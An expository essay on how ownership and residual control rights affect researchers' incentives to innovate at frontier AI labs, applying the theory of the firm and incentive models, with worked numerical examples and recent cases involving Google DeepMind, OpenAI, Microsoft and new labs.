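# Ownership, control rights and researchers' incentives to innovate in AI labs

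## Who owns an AI lab, and why ownership could affect its research

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. This takes scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, which labs often get from a much larger technology company. The larger company can buy the lab outright, becoming its acquirer, or remain a corporate partner that funds or supplies the lab without fully owning it. A corporate partner may hold a minority stake with contract rights, or its relationship with the lab may be limited to ordinary buying and selling. Economists have studied such choices since the 1930s in the theory of the firm, usually using examples such as printers, insurance agents or oil pipelines.

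If a technology company bought a frontier lab, would the lab's researchers work less hard, or choose ideas that are more likely to succeed? They would have the same skills the day after the sale, so it takes some theory to explain why a change of owner alone would affect their work.

### What a buyer can own

A buyer can own the weights of the lab's models (the numbers a model learns in training), the code that trains and runs them, the chips, the contracts with customers and suppliers, and the brand. But it cannot own what the researchers know. Much of that knowledge is never written down, such as which promising experiments failed, how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong, and whose hunches to trust. Researchers can take it to another employer, within the limits of trade secret law.

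Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, one of the two papers on which the modern theory rests, remark that buying a firm gives a boss no direct control over workers' human capital, "in the absence of slavery". This limit mattered at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, and Altman had his job back within days. Most of the directors behind the dismissal then left the board, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* in the *Harvard Law Review*. The board had the legal power to decide, but if it had held out, it might have kept the weights, the code and the brand while losing most of the people who could build the next model.

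*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), the other founding paper, describes the extreme version of this case, in which a client buys a law firm with a single lawyer. The client may be no better able to get a special service from that lawyer than before.

Unlike a lone lawyer, researchers at a frontier lab need equipment. Hart and Moore treat ownership of an asset as the power to exclude others from using it, and they show how this indirectly gives the owner power over people. A researcher whose work depends on a particular set of weights, codebase and cluster of chips has a reason to act in the interest of whoever can withhold them. OpenAI's staff would have had much less bargaining power without an offer from a company with plenty of chips.

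### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

A lab that contributes ideas and a cloud company (a firm that rents out computing power) that contributes compute (processing time on specialised chips) could stay separate and sign a contract. The contract would give the lab a set number of chips for a set number of years, at a set price, in return for access to the lab's models. But when they sign, nobody knows whether the lab will want a third of the chips for a line of research that does not exist yet, or who should sell a kind of product that neither side has imagined. A contract is incomplete when it cannot settle in advance what happens in every situation that may matter.

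When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what to do. Grossman and Hart give the example of a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If a second print run then turns out to be profitable, and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. They call this the residual right of control, which is the right to decide how an asset is used when no contract or law has settled the matter. In their theory, ownership consists only of residual control rights. It does not bring better information, since an outside partner could agree to the same audits as a subsidiary, and it does not make contracts cheaper to write.

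The missing clause does harm mainly because the two sides have usually already put money and effort into working with each other. The lab may have spent a year rewriting its training code for the cloud company's own chips, and the cloud company may have laid out a data centre to suit the lab's models. These are specific investments, worth much more inside the relationship than outside it. Once one side has made one, the other can use it to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. The partner's exposure can be large too. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

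Grossman and Hart assume that once an unforeseen situation arises, both sides can see what is at stake and will strike a sensible bargain, so the second print run goes ahead whoever owns the press. At that point, ownership affects only how they split the proceeds. But people who expect a poor split later will invest less now, and in the model all of the waste from hold-up comes from this reduced investment.

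### How ownership changes the incentive to invest

Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose the lab's researchers can develop a new training method at a cost to themselves of 60. Used with the cloud company's chips the method is worth 100, so it ought to go ahead. The contract does not cover it. Once the method exists the two sides bargain, and, as in Grossman and Hart's model, they split the gains from agreement equally:

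payoff = own fallback + ½ × (joint value − both sides' fallbacks)

A side's fallback is what it would have if the talks failed.

If the lab is independent and owns its code, it could take the method to another supplier and earn 40, while the cloud company would get nothing. An agreement between them adds 60, and the lab gets half. Its total is 40 + 30 = 70, which covers the cost, so the researchers develop the method. If the cloud company owns the lab and talks fail, the company keeps the code and earns 40 from it using other staff, while the researchers get nothing. Even with an agreement, the researchers would then get only 30, which doesn't cover the cost, so they don't develop the method.

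The cloud company can spend 60 on a data centre designed around the lab's models, which is again worth 100 in joint use. If the lab is independent and talks fail, the company is left with a building worth 10 to other customers. It can therefore expect 10 + 45 = 55, which is less than the cost of 60, so it does not build. If the company owns the lab, it can run the existing models there without the researchers' help, which raises its fallback to 40. It can then expect 40 + 30 = 70, so it builds.

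Integration, which puts the lab and the acquirer under one owner, therefore gains a data centre but loses a training method. The gain and the loss are equal in this example, but they would not be in practice. The right owner would then depend on whose investment is worth more and whose investment responds more to a change of owner.

Grossman and Hart reach a similar result without choosing specific numbers. They assume that whatever raises a side's total return also raises its return on a little extra investment. Under common ownership, the owner then invests too much and the other side too little. Under separate ownership, each side invests a moderate amount. Common ownership therefore suits a relationship in which one side's investment matters far more than the other's, and separate ownership suits one in which both matter somewhat. Although the talks never fail in the model, the prospect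 of failure supplies half of each side's incentive.

Grossman and Hart argue that an acquirer cannot escape the trade-off by promising to interfere only when interference helps. Under such a promise, the acquirer would buy the lab, leave the old head in charge, pay the old contract price for the lab's work and hand over the lab's profits as salary. If the promise could be enforced, integration could never do harm. But residual control rights cover the decisions that nobody could describe in advance, so nobody can write an enforceable promise about them. Any assurance of autonomy that an acquirer gives a lab, even a sincere one, has this weakness.

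### From owners to employees

Grossman and Hart wrote about the managers at the top of two firms. Most researchers at a frontier lab own little of it, whoever the main shareholder is, so Hart and Moore's extension is more useful for analyzing their incentives. In their example, a luxury yacht has a chef, a skipper and a single rich customer. The chef can learn a cuisine at a cost of 100, and the customer values the result at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. The chef would get only 80, so does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can ignore the skipper, who is easy to replace, and split the 240 with the customer alone. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine. The chef also gets 120 if the chef owns the yacht.

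A researcher does not always lose out when a large company owns the lab. If only that company could use the research, the researcher would have to reach an agreement with it anyway, and a separate owner of the lab would only take a share of the proceeds.

Hart and Moore separate two effects of a takeover on the acquired firm's staff. In the running case, a researcher gains because one owner can now grant access to both the models and the chips. The same researcher may lose because the old head of the lab no longer controls the models, so anyone who needs to work with both the old head and the models must now satisfy two people instead of one. This loss disappears if the old head is replaceable, but if the models are useless to the staff without the old head, the staff have less incentive to invest. On this account, a lab built around one irreplaceable scientist is a worse candidate for purchase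 than a lab with many capable leaders.

Grossman and Hart test their ideas on insurance, where the asset is the list of clients. An agent who owns the list can move clients to another insurer, and so can count on a return from serving them well. Grossman and Hart therefore expect agents to own the list where renewals depend heavily on their service. In property and casualty insurance, where policies are short and service matters, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums, compared with about 12% in life insurance. This pattern fits the theory, but it compares products and does not show what happened when ownership changed. Another economist, Howard Marvel, had already explained part of the pattern by who pays for the advertising.

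Applying this theory to AI research requires care, for three reasons. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, note that in some extensions of the model, taking assets away from people improves their incentives, for instance by discouraging them from jockeying for a larger share. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objected that the Hart–Moore model, taken literally, can explain only ownership by individuals, which is a problem when the owner is a listed company with many shareholders. The most important gap here, which Hart and Moore themselves point out, is that people in their main model choose how much to invest but not what kind of investment to make. The model can therefore address whether researchers would work less hard after a sale, but it is of little help in judging whether they would turn to safer ideas.

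### Rights to profit and rights to decide

A share of a lab's profits and control of the lab often go together, but they need not. Hart and Moore argue that a company can get part of another firm's profits by contract, and needs to buy the firm only if it wants to control the assets. Three current arrangements combine profit and control rights differently.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, wholly owns Google DeepMind, which grew out of Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in August that the lab's head reports to Alphabet's chief executive. Microsoft has a 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. It also holds contract rights, which Microsoft (2026) listed when the two companies amended their agreement in April. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat,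 two of Google's best-known engineers, founded Discovery Loop with two colleagues in August 2026. The company raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round from investors including Alphabet, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026).

| Lab | Large company's role | Its claim on the lab's earnings | Who decides what no contract settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet is sole owner | All profits | Alphabet |
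| OpenAI | Microsoft is minority shareholder, main cloud supplier and licensee | 27% stake, plus a capped share of revenue until 2030 | OpenAI for its models, Microsoft for its data centres |
| Discovery Loop | Alphabet is one investor among many, and Google is a cloud partner | A stake from the first funding round | Discovery Loop |

Alphabet's stake in Discovery Loop is corporate venture capital (CVC), a minority investment by an established operating company in a young firm. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, which led the round, supply independent venture capital (IVC), from funds that seek only a financial return. A corporate investor may also want the technology or want to keep it from a rival.

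### How to tell whether a lab innovates

Innovation can't be observed directly, so researchers count things that should accompany it. All of these counts are imperfect, and they share a flaw that matters for studying ownership, since a change of owner can change the counts even when the inventing stays the same.

Patents are the most common measure of innovation, because the records are public and go back a long way. They leave out inventions that a firm keeps secret or doesn't bother to patent, and software has many of these. A large acquirer with a patent department may also file more applications on the same ideas than the lab would have. Citations from later patents or papers help to distinguish important inventions from trivial ones, but they take years to build up. An acquirer's engineers may also cite a lab's work more after the purchase simply because they now know about it.

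Counts of scientific papers capture some of what patents leave out. But an owner who worries about competitors can hold papers back, so a drop in publications may reflect secrecy rather than a shortage of ideas. Rankings of AI models are quick and hard to keep secret, and they measure something customers care about. But they depend on the quantity of chips and data as well as the quality of ideas, so a lab whose new owner gives it five times the compute can rise in the rankings without better ideas.

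Staff moves are the closest evidence of where researchers themselves think they can do good work, but people also leave for money, because a rival approaches them, or after a long career in one place. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's reorganisation in August 2026 followed delays to its models and a string of high-profile exits. Such departures could reflect frustration with the owner or generous outside offers, and the number of departures alone doesn't show which.

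Measures of activity are even weaker. Dean reports that Discovery Loop, which has a founding team of 43, has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and is at least ten times as productive per person as what the team has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". The announcement does not name the metrics, and counting loops gives a loop that fails the same weight as one that leads to a discovery.

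### Four positions

Economists and observers of research have given four main answers to who should control a lab. The first is that the lab should own its inventions, because the researchers' effort matters most and they work harder when they can keep the results. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole put this argument into a formal model in 1994. The second is that the acquirer should own and direct the lab, because compute and capital are the decisive contributions and a single owner can commit them without fear of hold-up. The third is that the lab and its corporate partner should divide control, because both make important investments and neither will invest without some protection. The fourth is that legal ownership matters less than who runs the research from day to day. An owner has formal authority, the legal right to decide, but real authority, effective control over the decision, usually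 lies with whoever knows most about it.

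## The case for the lab owning its own inventions

*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) gives the standard argument for lab ownership, applying Grossman and Hart's theory to research. In *Incitations à innover*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Aghion (2016) introduces the model by asking why universities and independent laboratories do most basic research, while applied research tends to happen inside the companies that will use it. His explanation is that the researchers' effort matters more in basic research and the company's investment more in applied research, and that ownership tends to go to the side whose contribution matters more.

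### The model

A research contract has even more gaps than a contract for printing a book. Nobody can describe an invention before it exists, outsiders can't easily measure how hard a researcher is thinking, and a court would struggle to check whether the finished product is as good as promised. But the two sides can agree at the start on who will own whatever the research produces.

In the model, a research unit works on an invention for a customer, meaning anyone who benefits from it directly. The customer could be a company that sells the invention, a final user, or a supplier of something used alongside it. In AI, the research unit is the lab and the customer is the large technology company, called the partner below whether it has bought the lab or only signed a contract with it.

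After the lab and its partner agree on ownership, the lab puts in effort and the partner puts in money or equipment. Both contributions raise the chance of success, but the contract can't require either. If they produce an invention, the two sides bargain over its value.

Each side anticipates that bargain when deciding how much to contribute. If the lab owns the invention, the partner needs the lab's permission to use it and the lab needs the partner to make money from it, so they split the value equally. Each side then receives only half of the value its contribution adds, so both hold back somewhat. If the partner owns the invention, it doesn't have to pay anyone for permission. The lab gains nothing from success and makes no effort, while the partner keeps the whole value and invests fully.

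Real researchers keep working when someone else owns the results, because they have salaries, curiosity and reputations to motivate them. Zero effort in the model means that they do only the work an employer can check and pay for, and nothing extra, such as spending a weekend on a hunch.

### A worked example

Aghion and Tirole leave open exactly how effort and investment affect the chance of success. The example here is a simplification, with formulas chosen to keep the arithmetic short. The invention is worth 1 if it succeeds. Lab effort is *e*, partner investment is *E*, and

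chance of success = *a* × *e* + *b* × *E*

where *a* and *b* measure how much each side's contribution helps. Effort costs the lab *e*²/2 and investment costs the partner *E*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. A side that will receive a share *s* of the prize contributes until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For the lab that point is *e* = *a* × *s*, and for the partner it is *E* = *b* × *s*.

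Suppose the two contributions are equally useful, with *a* and *b* both 0.8.

| | Lab owns the invention | Partner owns the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's effort | 0.4 | 0 |
| Partner's investment | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of success | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Combined cost | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Lab's expected gain | 0.24 | 0 |
| Partner's expected gain | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Surplus (both gains together) | 0.48 | 0.32 |

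The invention is equally likely to succeed in both cases. Lab ownership produces a larger surplus because two moderate contributions cost less than one very large one. The two sides would do better still if a contract could fix their contributions. Each would then contribute 0.625, success would be certain, and the surplus would be about 0.61.

Lab ownership creates more value, but the partner prefers to own the invention because it then expects 0.32 instead of 0.24. It will give up ownership only if the lab pays it at least 0.08. Ownership is worth 0.24 to the lab, so any price between 0.08 and 0.24 would leave both better off. But a new lab may have no money, in which case the partner keeps ownership and the two sides lose 0.16 of value they could have shared.

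Promising to pay the partner later, out of the prize, would weaken the lab's own incentive to work. If the lab promises the partner half of its own half, it expects to keep only a quarter of the prize, so it cuts its effort from 0.4 to 0.2. The partner invests more, but its expected gain is 0.30, still less than 0.32. With these numbers, the partner does best when the lab gets no share.

Selling part of the lab to an outside investor doesn't solve the problem either. If the investor buys half of the lab, the researchers again expect a quarter of the prize and work less. The partner then expects less from the lab's work, so it wants 0.16 to give up ownership. The investor's stake is worth only 0.12, and no other size of stake raises enough money.

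### When a partner will give up ownership

The same steps show that, in general, the surplus is 3(*a*² + *b*²)/8 if the lab owns the invention and *b*²/2 if the partner owns it. Lab ownership is therefore more efficient when 3*a*² is greater than *b*², that is, when *a* is more than about 0.58*b*. It can be the better arrangement even when the lab's effort is a good deal less useful than the partner's investment.

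The partner considers only its own gain, which is *a*²/4 + *b*²/8 if the lab owns the invention and *b*²/2 if the partner does. Without payment, it prefers lab ownership only when *a* is more than about 1.22*b*. When *a* is between 0.58*b* and 1.22*b*, the lab ought to own its inventions but will do so only if it can pay the partner. The exact limits depend on the simplified formulas, but the gap between them exists because the partner ignores the lab's gain.

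A rich partner can buy a lab's inventions if they would be worth more in the partner's hands, but a poor lab can't afford to buy inventions that would be worth more in its own. The theory therefore predicts that when the wrong party owns research, it will usually be because large companies own too much rather than too little.

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, looked for this pattern in biotechnology, where small research firms often sign agreements with large drug companies. They found that research firms with more money kept more of the control rights. Aghion describes a sample of 200 contracts in which the financing company received a large share of the rights to early-stage projects, even though the researchers' contribution should matter most at that stage. Aghion suggests that shortage of cash outweighed everything else, but also that the sample may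 have been too small or that drug research may be unusually expensive from the start. The contracts therefore support the claim about cash better than the claim that ownership follows the more important contribution. In *The Management of Innovation: Experimental Evidence*, Kusterer and Schmitz (2017) found in a laboratory experiment that the partner is less reluctant to give up ownership when the two sides can communicate.

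Lab ownership has less of an advantage when the partner needs the inventors' help to use an invention. The model assumes that the partner doesn't need it, but a new AI training method may work badly without the people who devised it. Suppose the method is worth only 0.6 to the partner without their help. The researchers can then bargain for 0.2 of the prize even when the partner owns the method, so they make some effort. This raises the surplus under partner ownership from 0.32 to 0.42, which removes most of the advantage of lab ownership.

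Owning its inventions can also discourage a lab from sharing what it knows. Aghion considers a first invention that leads to a second. If the lab explains the first to its partner, the partner may compete with it to develop the second. An independent AI lab has the same reason to keep its training methods from a cloud company that is building its own models, even if sharing them would help both use the chips better.

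### Why large firms reward uncertain research badly

Aghion and Tirole's model covers how much effort researchers make. A separate argument concerns the kind of work that large companies encourage, and it would apply even if the researchers were well paid. In *Agency Costs and Innovation*, Holmström (1988) set out to explain why small firms seemed to produce more than their share of important innovations. He acknowledged that this pattern was disputable and that small firms might even be innovating too much.

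The argument begins with a researcher whose results depend partly on effort and partly on luck. The employer sees only the results. Paying for results encourages effort, but it also exposes the researcher to luck, and a researcher who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. In Holmström's model the best share of the results to pay is

share = 1 / (1 + *r* × *k* × *σ*²)

where *r* is the researcher's dislike of risk, *k* is how quickly effort becomes costly, and *σ*² is the variance of the results, a measure of how much luck affects them. If *r* and *k* are both 1, a researcher on predictable work with a variance of 0.25 should receive 80% of what the work brings in. One on uncertain work with a variance of 4 should receive 20%. Weak rewards are therefore a sensible response to uncertain research, and so is closer supervision to make up for them.

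If the same people do both kinds of work, a strong reward for the predictable work would draw their attention away from the research, while a weak reward for everything would make them careless about the predictable work. Holmström concludes that different people should do the two kinds of work, preferably in different firms. He also shows that an employer may choose a routine project over a riskier one with a higher expected return, simply because effort on the routine project is easier to reward. Unlike the Hart–Moore model, this result gives a reason why researchers in a large company might end up working on safer ideas.

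A large company could try to copy the incentives of an independent lab by giving researchers the rights to their own inventions. Holmström objects that the researchers would be using the company's equipment without paying for it. They would favour expensive projects, and projects that improved their own reputations whether or not the projects worked. In an AI lab, a researcher who owned the result of a training run but didn't pay for the chips would always ask for a bigger run. The company could charge researchers for equipment, but it would have to set the price itself, and it has a financial interest in what that price is.

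A takeover of a listed research firm also removes the information that investors provide by pricing its shares every day. Holmström describes how General Motors tried to preserve this information after buying EDS, a computer services company. GM issued a separate class of shares whose value depended on EDS's results and gave EDS's managers large holdings. But the two managements argued over what GM should pay EDS for its services. GM now had the control rights, so EDS's managers had lost the bargaining power they had before the sale, and GM could influence the profits that the share price depended on. An acquirer that gave a lab's staff shares in the lab's own results would have similar arguments over the price of compute.

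Closer supervision could replace the lost information if companies could trust supervisors to use it well. Holmström doubts they can, because a manager spending the company's money has little reason to be strict with subordinates who are helpful or flattering. The company responds with rules, written justifications and several layers of approval. These limit favouritism but make it harder for unfamiliar projects to get funding. The company then promotes people who fit in and passes over some inventive people who don't.

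Much of this argument is about size rather than ownership. An independent lab that has thousands of staff and sells its models on a large scale also mixes research with routine work and has its own approval procedures. Selling such a lab to a bigger company may therefore change less than Holmström's comparison of large and small firms suggests. His point about lost bargaining power does depend on ownership. He expects founders who sell their company but stay on as managers to put in less effort, because they no longer own the assets their effort improves.

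### Tolerating early failure and rewarding late success

In Manso's (2011) model, from *Motivating Innovation*, ordinary performance pay pushes researchers towards familiar methods even though they don't mind risk. This is a different problem from Holmström's, in which researchers need protection from luck.

The model has two periods, and in each a researcher can use a conventional method or try a new one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time, while the new method is equally likely to be useless or to work 80% of the time. The new method's chance of success on the first try is then only 40%. But a success would show that it works 80% of the time, and the researcher could use it again in the second period. After a failure, the researcher would go back to the conventional method.

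Always using the conventional method produces an average of one success over the two periods. Trying the new method first produces an average of 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02. So the new method is worth trying, even though it is more likely than the conventional one to fail in the first period.

Suppose the employer pays a fixed bonus for each success and dismisses anyone who fails in the first period. If both methods take the same effort, the researcher can expect 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 bonuses from the conventional method and 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72 from the new one. The threat of dismissal makes the conventional method the better choice for the researcher, and the employer ends up with fewer good ideas.

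Manso works out the cheapest contract that leads researchers to explore. It pays nothing extra for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays well for two successes in a row and also pays for a success that follows a failure. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may reward early failure, since failure is then evidence that the researcher tried something new. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, although each has one success.

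Such a contract works only if the researcher believes the employer will keep to it. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can motivate conventional work as well as a long one, but is always worse at motivating exploration and sometimes can't motivate it at all. Large companies find this kind of promise hard to make. They can give a chief executive share options that take years to pay out, but they often have no agreed measure of a junior researcher's long-term contribution, so they have to rely on a reputation for tolerating failure.

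Even when a company sincerely tries to tolerate failure, its employees may still avoid risk. Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new services and told the team in charge that 30% of its experiments should fail. Only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader said they were still trying to sell themselves to the rest of the bank and that "if we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Manso also cites evidence that managers in conglomerates avoid novel projects because headquarters may move their resources elsewhere after a failure.

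An acquirer can break a promise to be patient with a lab, just as it can break a promise of autonomy, because it keeps the right to move chips and staff to another project. Researchers who hold shares in an independent lab depend less on such promises. If their idea succeeds after three bad years, their shares rise in value whether or not anyone remembers who deserved a bonus.

But independence does not guarantee patience. A young lab that has to raise money every year may be less able to survive a failed training run than a division of a very profitable company. The best evidence for Manso's theory also comes from patient funding, not from researchers owning their results. Manso and two colleagues compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with those funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The Hughes programme backs people instead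 of projects, for five years at a time, and its first review is lenient. The government grants support particular projects for three to five years and may not be renewed. The comparison favoured the longer and more tolerant funding. A large company could offer similar terms if it could convince researchers that the terms would last.

### Whether "the lab" has an incentive

Aghion and Tirole treat the research unit as a single person who decides how hard to work and keeps half the value of the invention. But a frontier lab may have thousands of employees, and their contracts usually give the lab the rights to what they invent, so most of the people who make a lab's inventions don't own them. Aghion and Tirole use their model to explain some of the legal rules behind this, such as the doctrine that an employer owns an invention it hired someone to make.

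Suppose, in the worked example, that several researchers share the lab's work equally, at the same total cost as before, and each owns an equal part of the lab. A researcher who makes an extra effort bears the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to colleagues, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Economists call this free riding. With three researchers, total effort falls to a third of its earlier level and the surplus falls from 0.48 to 0.34. With four, the surplus is 0.315, slightly less than the 0.32 that partner ownership would produce. So if people respond only to their own share of the profits, lab ownership loses its advantage long before a lab has thousands of staff.

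Outside investors weaken the incentive in the same way. Even if the researchers could act as one person, they would respond only to the share of the lab they owned. In the example, they need to keep about 27% of the lab together for lab ownership to be worthwhile. If investors hold 80%, the surplus is 0.30, and lab ownership is no better than ownership by the partner.

Supporters of lab ownership can argue that employee shares in an independent lab reward research more strongly than shares in a large acquirer. Suppose a researcher owns 0.01% of a lab and has an idea that adds $1 billion to its value. The researcher gains $100,000. If the researcher instead held shares of the same total value in an acquirer worth ten times as much, the same idea would bring only $10,000. Even shares in the lab are a weak reward for the many researchers whose work adds far less than $1 billion, or who can't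 tell how much it adds.

Founders' control is a better answer to free riding, and Holmström's account of supervision helps to explain why. Managers who own a large part of a firm lose their own money when they reward the wrong people, so the firm can let them use their judgement instead of following rules. A founder with a large stake can give a bonus or more chips to a researcher whose project failed for good reasons, without justifying it to a committee. The researchers need not own much themselves, as long as the founder notices good work. Holmström warns that this may not hold when there are many employees, and a founder can't know thousands of people's work well. Founders can keep control after outside investors have bought most of the shares, but they have less reason to reward people wisely when their own stake is small.

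Another difficulty is that some labs are no longer poor. A lab with Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion can pay cash for computing power instead of giving a partner rights over its inventions, so a partner should no longer be able to keep ownership merely because the lab can't pay. This weakens Aghion and Tirole's reason for expecting large companies to own too much, but not their case for lab ownership. In fact, if a lab can rent all the chips it needs at a market price, the partner makes no special investment that needs protecting, and there is little reason for the partner to own anything the lab invents.

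The money usually comes from selling shares, however, and each sale reduces the researchers' stake in the lab. A lab can therefore raise enough cash and still lose much of the incentive that ownership was supposed to provide. It may also need chips on a scale that only a few companies can supply, and those companies may want more than the market price.

Competition between buyers helps the lab regardless of its wealth. In the worked example, suppose a rival of the partner would pay 0.5 for the invention. The lab can now expect 0.75 of the prize instead of 0.5, and raises its effort from 0.4 to 0.6. But the partner now expects less and halves its investment, and the surplus falls from 0.48 to 0.44. More competition strengthens the researchers' incentives, but it increases the surplus only if their effort matters more than the partner's investment.

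Individual researchers benefit when labs compete to hire them, even if they own no shares. Someone who has made an important discovery can ask for better pay or leave for a lab that will offer it. Fulghieri and Sevilir (2011), in *Mergers, Spinoffs, and Employee Incentives*, model this for firms that compete for both customers and staff. They find that a merger between rivals can weaken employees' incentives to innovate, and that in industries that depend on innovation this loss can outweigh what the merged firm gains from facing less competition. On this argument, it matters who acquires a lab, because researchers lose a potential employer only if the buyer already has a frontier lab of its own.

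## The case for the acquirer owning and directing the lab

In Aghion and Tirole's model, ownership by the lab is better only when the researchers' effort matters enough. Supporters of acquisition can accept this and still argue that in frontier AI the acquirer makes the decisive contribution. A large training run takes more chips than most companies could buy, and several labs may have much the same ideas about how to use them.

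Suppose lab effort in the worked example becomes less useful and partner investment slightly more useful, so that *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.9.

| | Lab owns the invention | Acquirer owns the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's effort | 0.2 | 0 |
| Partner's or acquirer's investment | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Chance of success | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Surplus | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Acquirer ownership now produces the larger surplus, even though the researchers make no extra effort. The sale is also easy to arrange, because the lab gives up an expected gain of 0.22 while the acquirer's expected gain rises by 0.26, so a price between the two leaves both better off. However, the money goes to the lab's shareholders, and the researchers who stop making the extra effort may not be among them.

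### Whether compute is the right kind of investment

This result holds only if no contract can settle the partner's investment in advance. If the two sides could contract for the partner to invest 0.9, the lab could keep ownership, the researchers would keep their incentive, and the surplus would be about 0.47, higher than under either arrangement in the table. Showing that compute matters a great deal is therefore not enough to justify the acquirer's ownership, just as a lab's need for electricity doesn't justify ownership by a power company.

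Some compute now trades rather like electricity, and a chip that one tenant can return and another can take is not a specific investment. Mirendil, a new frontier lab, rents both Google's own chips and Nvidia's from Google's cloud business. According to Tarre (2026), in *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research*, the lab wanted to match different kinds of work to different chips, and the deal got it computing power quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in late 2026, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that some start-ups had rented more than they could use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Anthropic returned chips to SpaceX, a rival developer, and SpaceX cut its rents.

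But a lab can't rent everything a partner can contribute. The surplus followed several years of almost unlimited demand for chips. In a shortage, a contract guarantees only the quantity written in it, and a lab that suddenly needs more depends on what its supplier is willing to provide. A contract also can't require the supplier's engineers to have good ideas, yet the supplier's most valuable help may be design work, such as planning a chip around the lab's next model or rewriting software so that the lab's code runs faster.

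Hart and Moore show that two assets should have the same owner if each is useless without the other, because a second owner only adds another person to bargain with. A model's weights are useless without chips, but a lab can usually run them on another company's chips. Switching takes some money and engineers' time. The case for common ownership is therefore strongest when a lab's code works well on only one company's hardware. It is weaker for a lab like Mirendil, which also uses Nvidia chips that other suppliers rent out.

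An AI lab can have more trouble reaching customers than renting chips. A company with a search engine or a widely used office program can offer a new model to its existing users immediately, while an independent lab has to find its own customers or bargain for access to someone else's. Licensing a finished model to several companies can solve much of this problem. It helps less when the product and the model have to change together, because each side has to do work that is of little use to anyone else.

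### Freedom and direction

An owner can also tell researchers what to work on. Holmström mainly saw the dangers of close supervision, but *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) works out when it helps. The paper compares universities, where scientists choose their own projects, with companies, where the owner chooses.

In the model, a line of research passes through a series of stages and leads to a product only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist studies the idea so far and then prefers one of two approaches. Only the practical approach has a chance of carrying the idea to the next stage, but the scientist may find the alternative more interesting or expect more prestige from it. Nobody knows which approach the scientist will prefer until he or she has studied the idea.

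A university pays a basic wage *R* and lets the scientist choose. A company always wants the practical approach and can enforce it, for example by buying equipment that suits nothing else. It can't make a believable promise to hold back, so scientists ask for extra pay in advance. If *α* is the chance that a scientist will prefer the practical approach, and having to follow the less attractive approach is as bad as losing *z* in pay, then

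directed wage = *R* + (1 − *α*) × *z*

The company pays this wage whether or not the scientist turns out to mind.

In an invented example, a free scientist earns 1, *z* is 4, and scientists prefer the practical approach half the time, so a directed scientist earns 1 + (0.5 × 4) = 3. The research has two stages, the practical approach has a 0.2 chance of succeeding at each, and the finished product is worth 100. The calculation starts with the last stage because its value is the reward for completing the first.

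| | Directed scientist | Free scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage | 0.2 × 100 − 3 = 17 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 9 |
| First stage | 0.2 × 17 − 3 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 17 − 1 = 0.7 |

Success at the last stage yields a product worth 100, so an extra 2 in wages matters much less than the risk that the scientist works on something else. The first stage leads only to a project worth 17, so wages matter more and freedom is the better choice. In general, direction is better when the chance of success multiplied by the value of completing the stage is greater than *z*, which is 4 here. The result is 20 at the last stage and 3.4 at the first.

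Because the value of completing a stage rises as the product gets closer, a project should never return to free scientists once it has moved to directed ones. Aghion and colleagues prove that this holds even if later stages are less likely to succeed than earlier ones. They also prove that if a line of research has enough stages, a company won't start it on its own. If the product in the example were worth 85, a company that directed both stages would expect to lose 0.2, so it would not start. But the project would be worth 0.4 with a free scientist at the first stage and a directed one at the second.

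In the two-stage example, leaving the first scientist free to choose their own work saves money but lowers the chance of a finished product from 4% to 2%. Freedom can instead raise the chance of success when employers decide how many scientists to hire, because they can afford more scientists if they leave them free. Aghion and colleagues give an eight-stage example in which scientists with this freedom cost nothing to employ. The chance of success is 7.8% if the first three stages take place in a university, but 4.4% if a company takes over after the first stage, because the company would put only about two scientists on the second stage.

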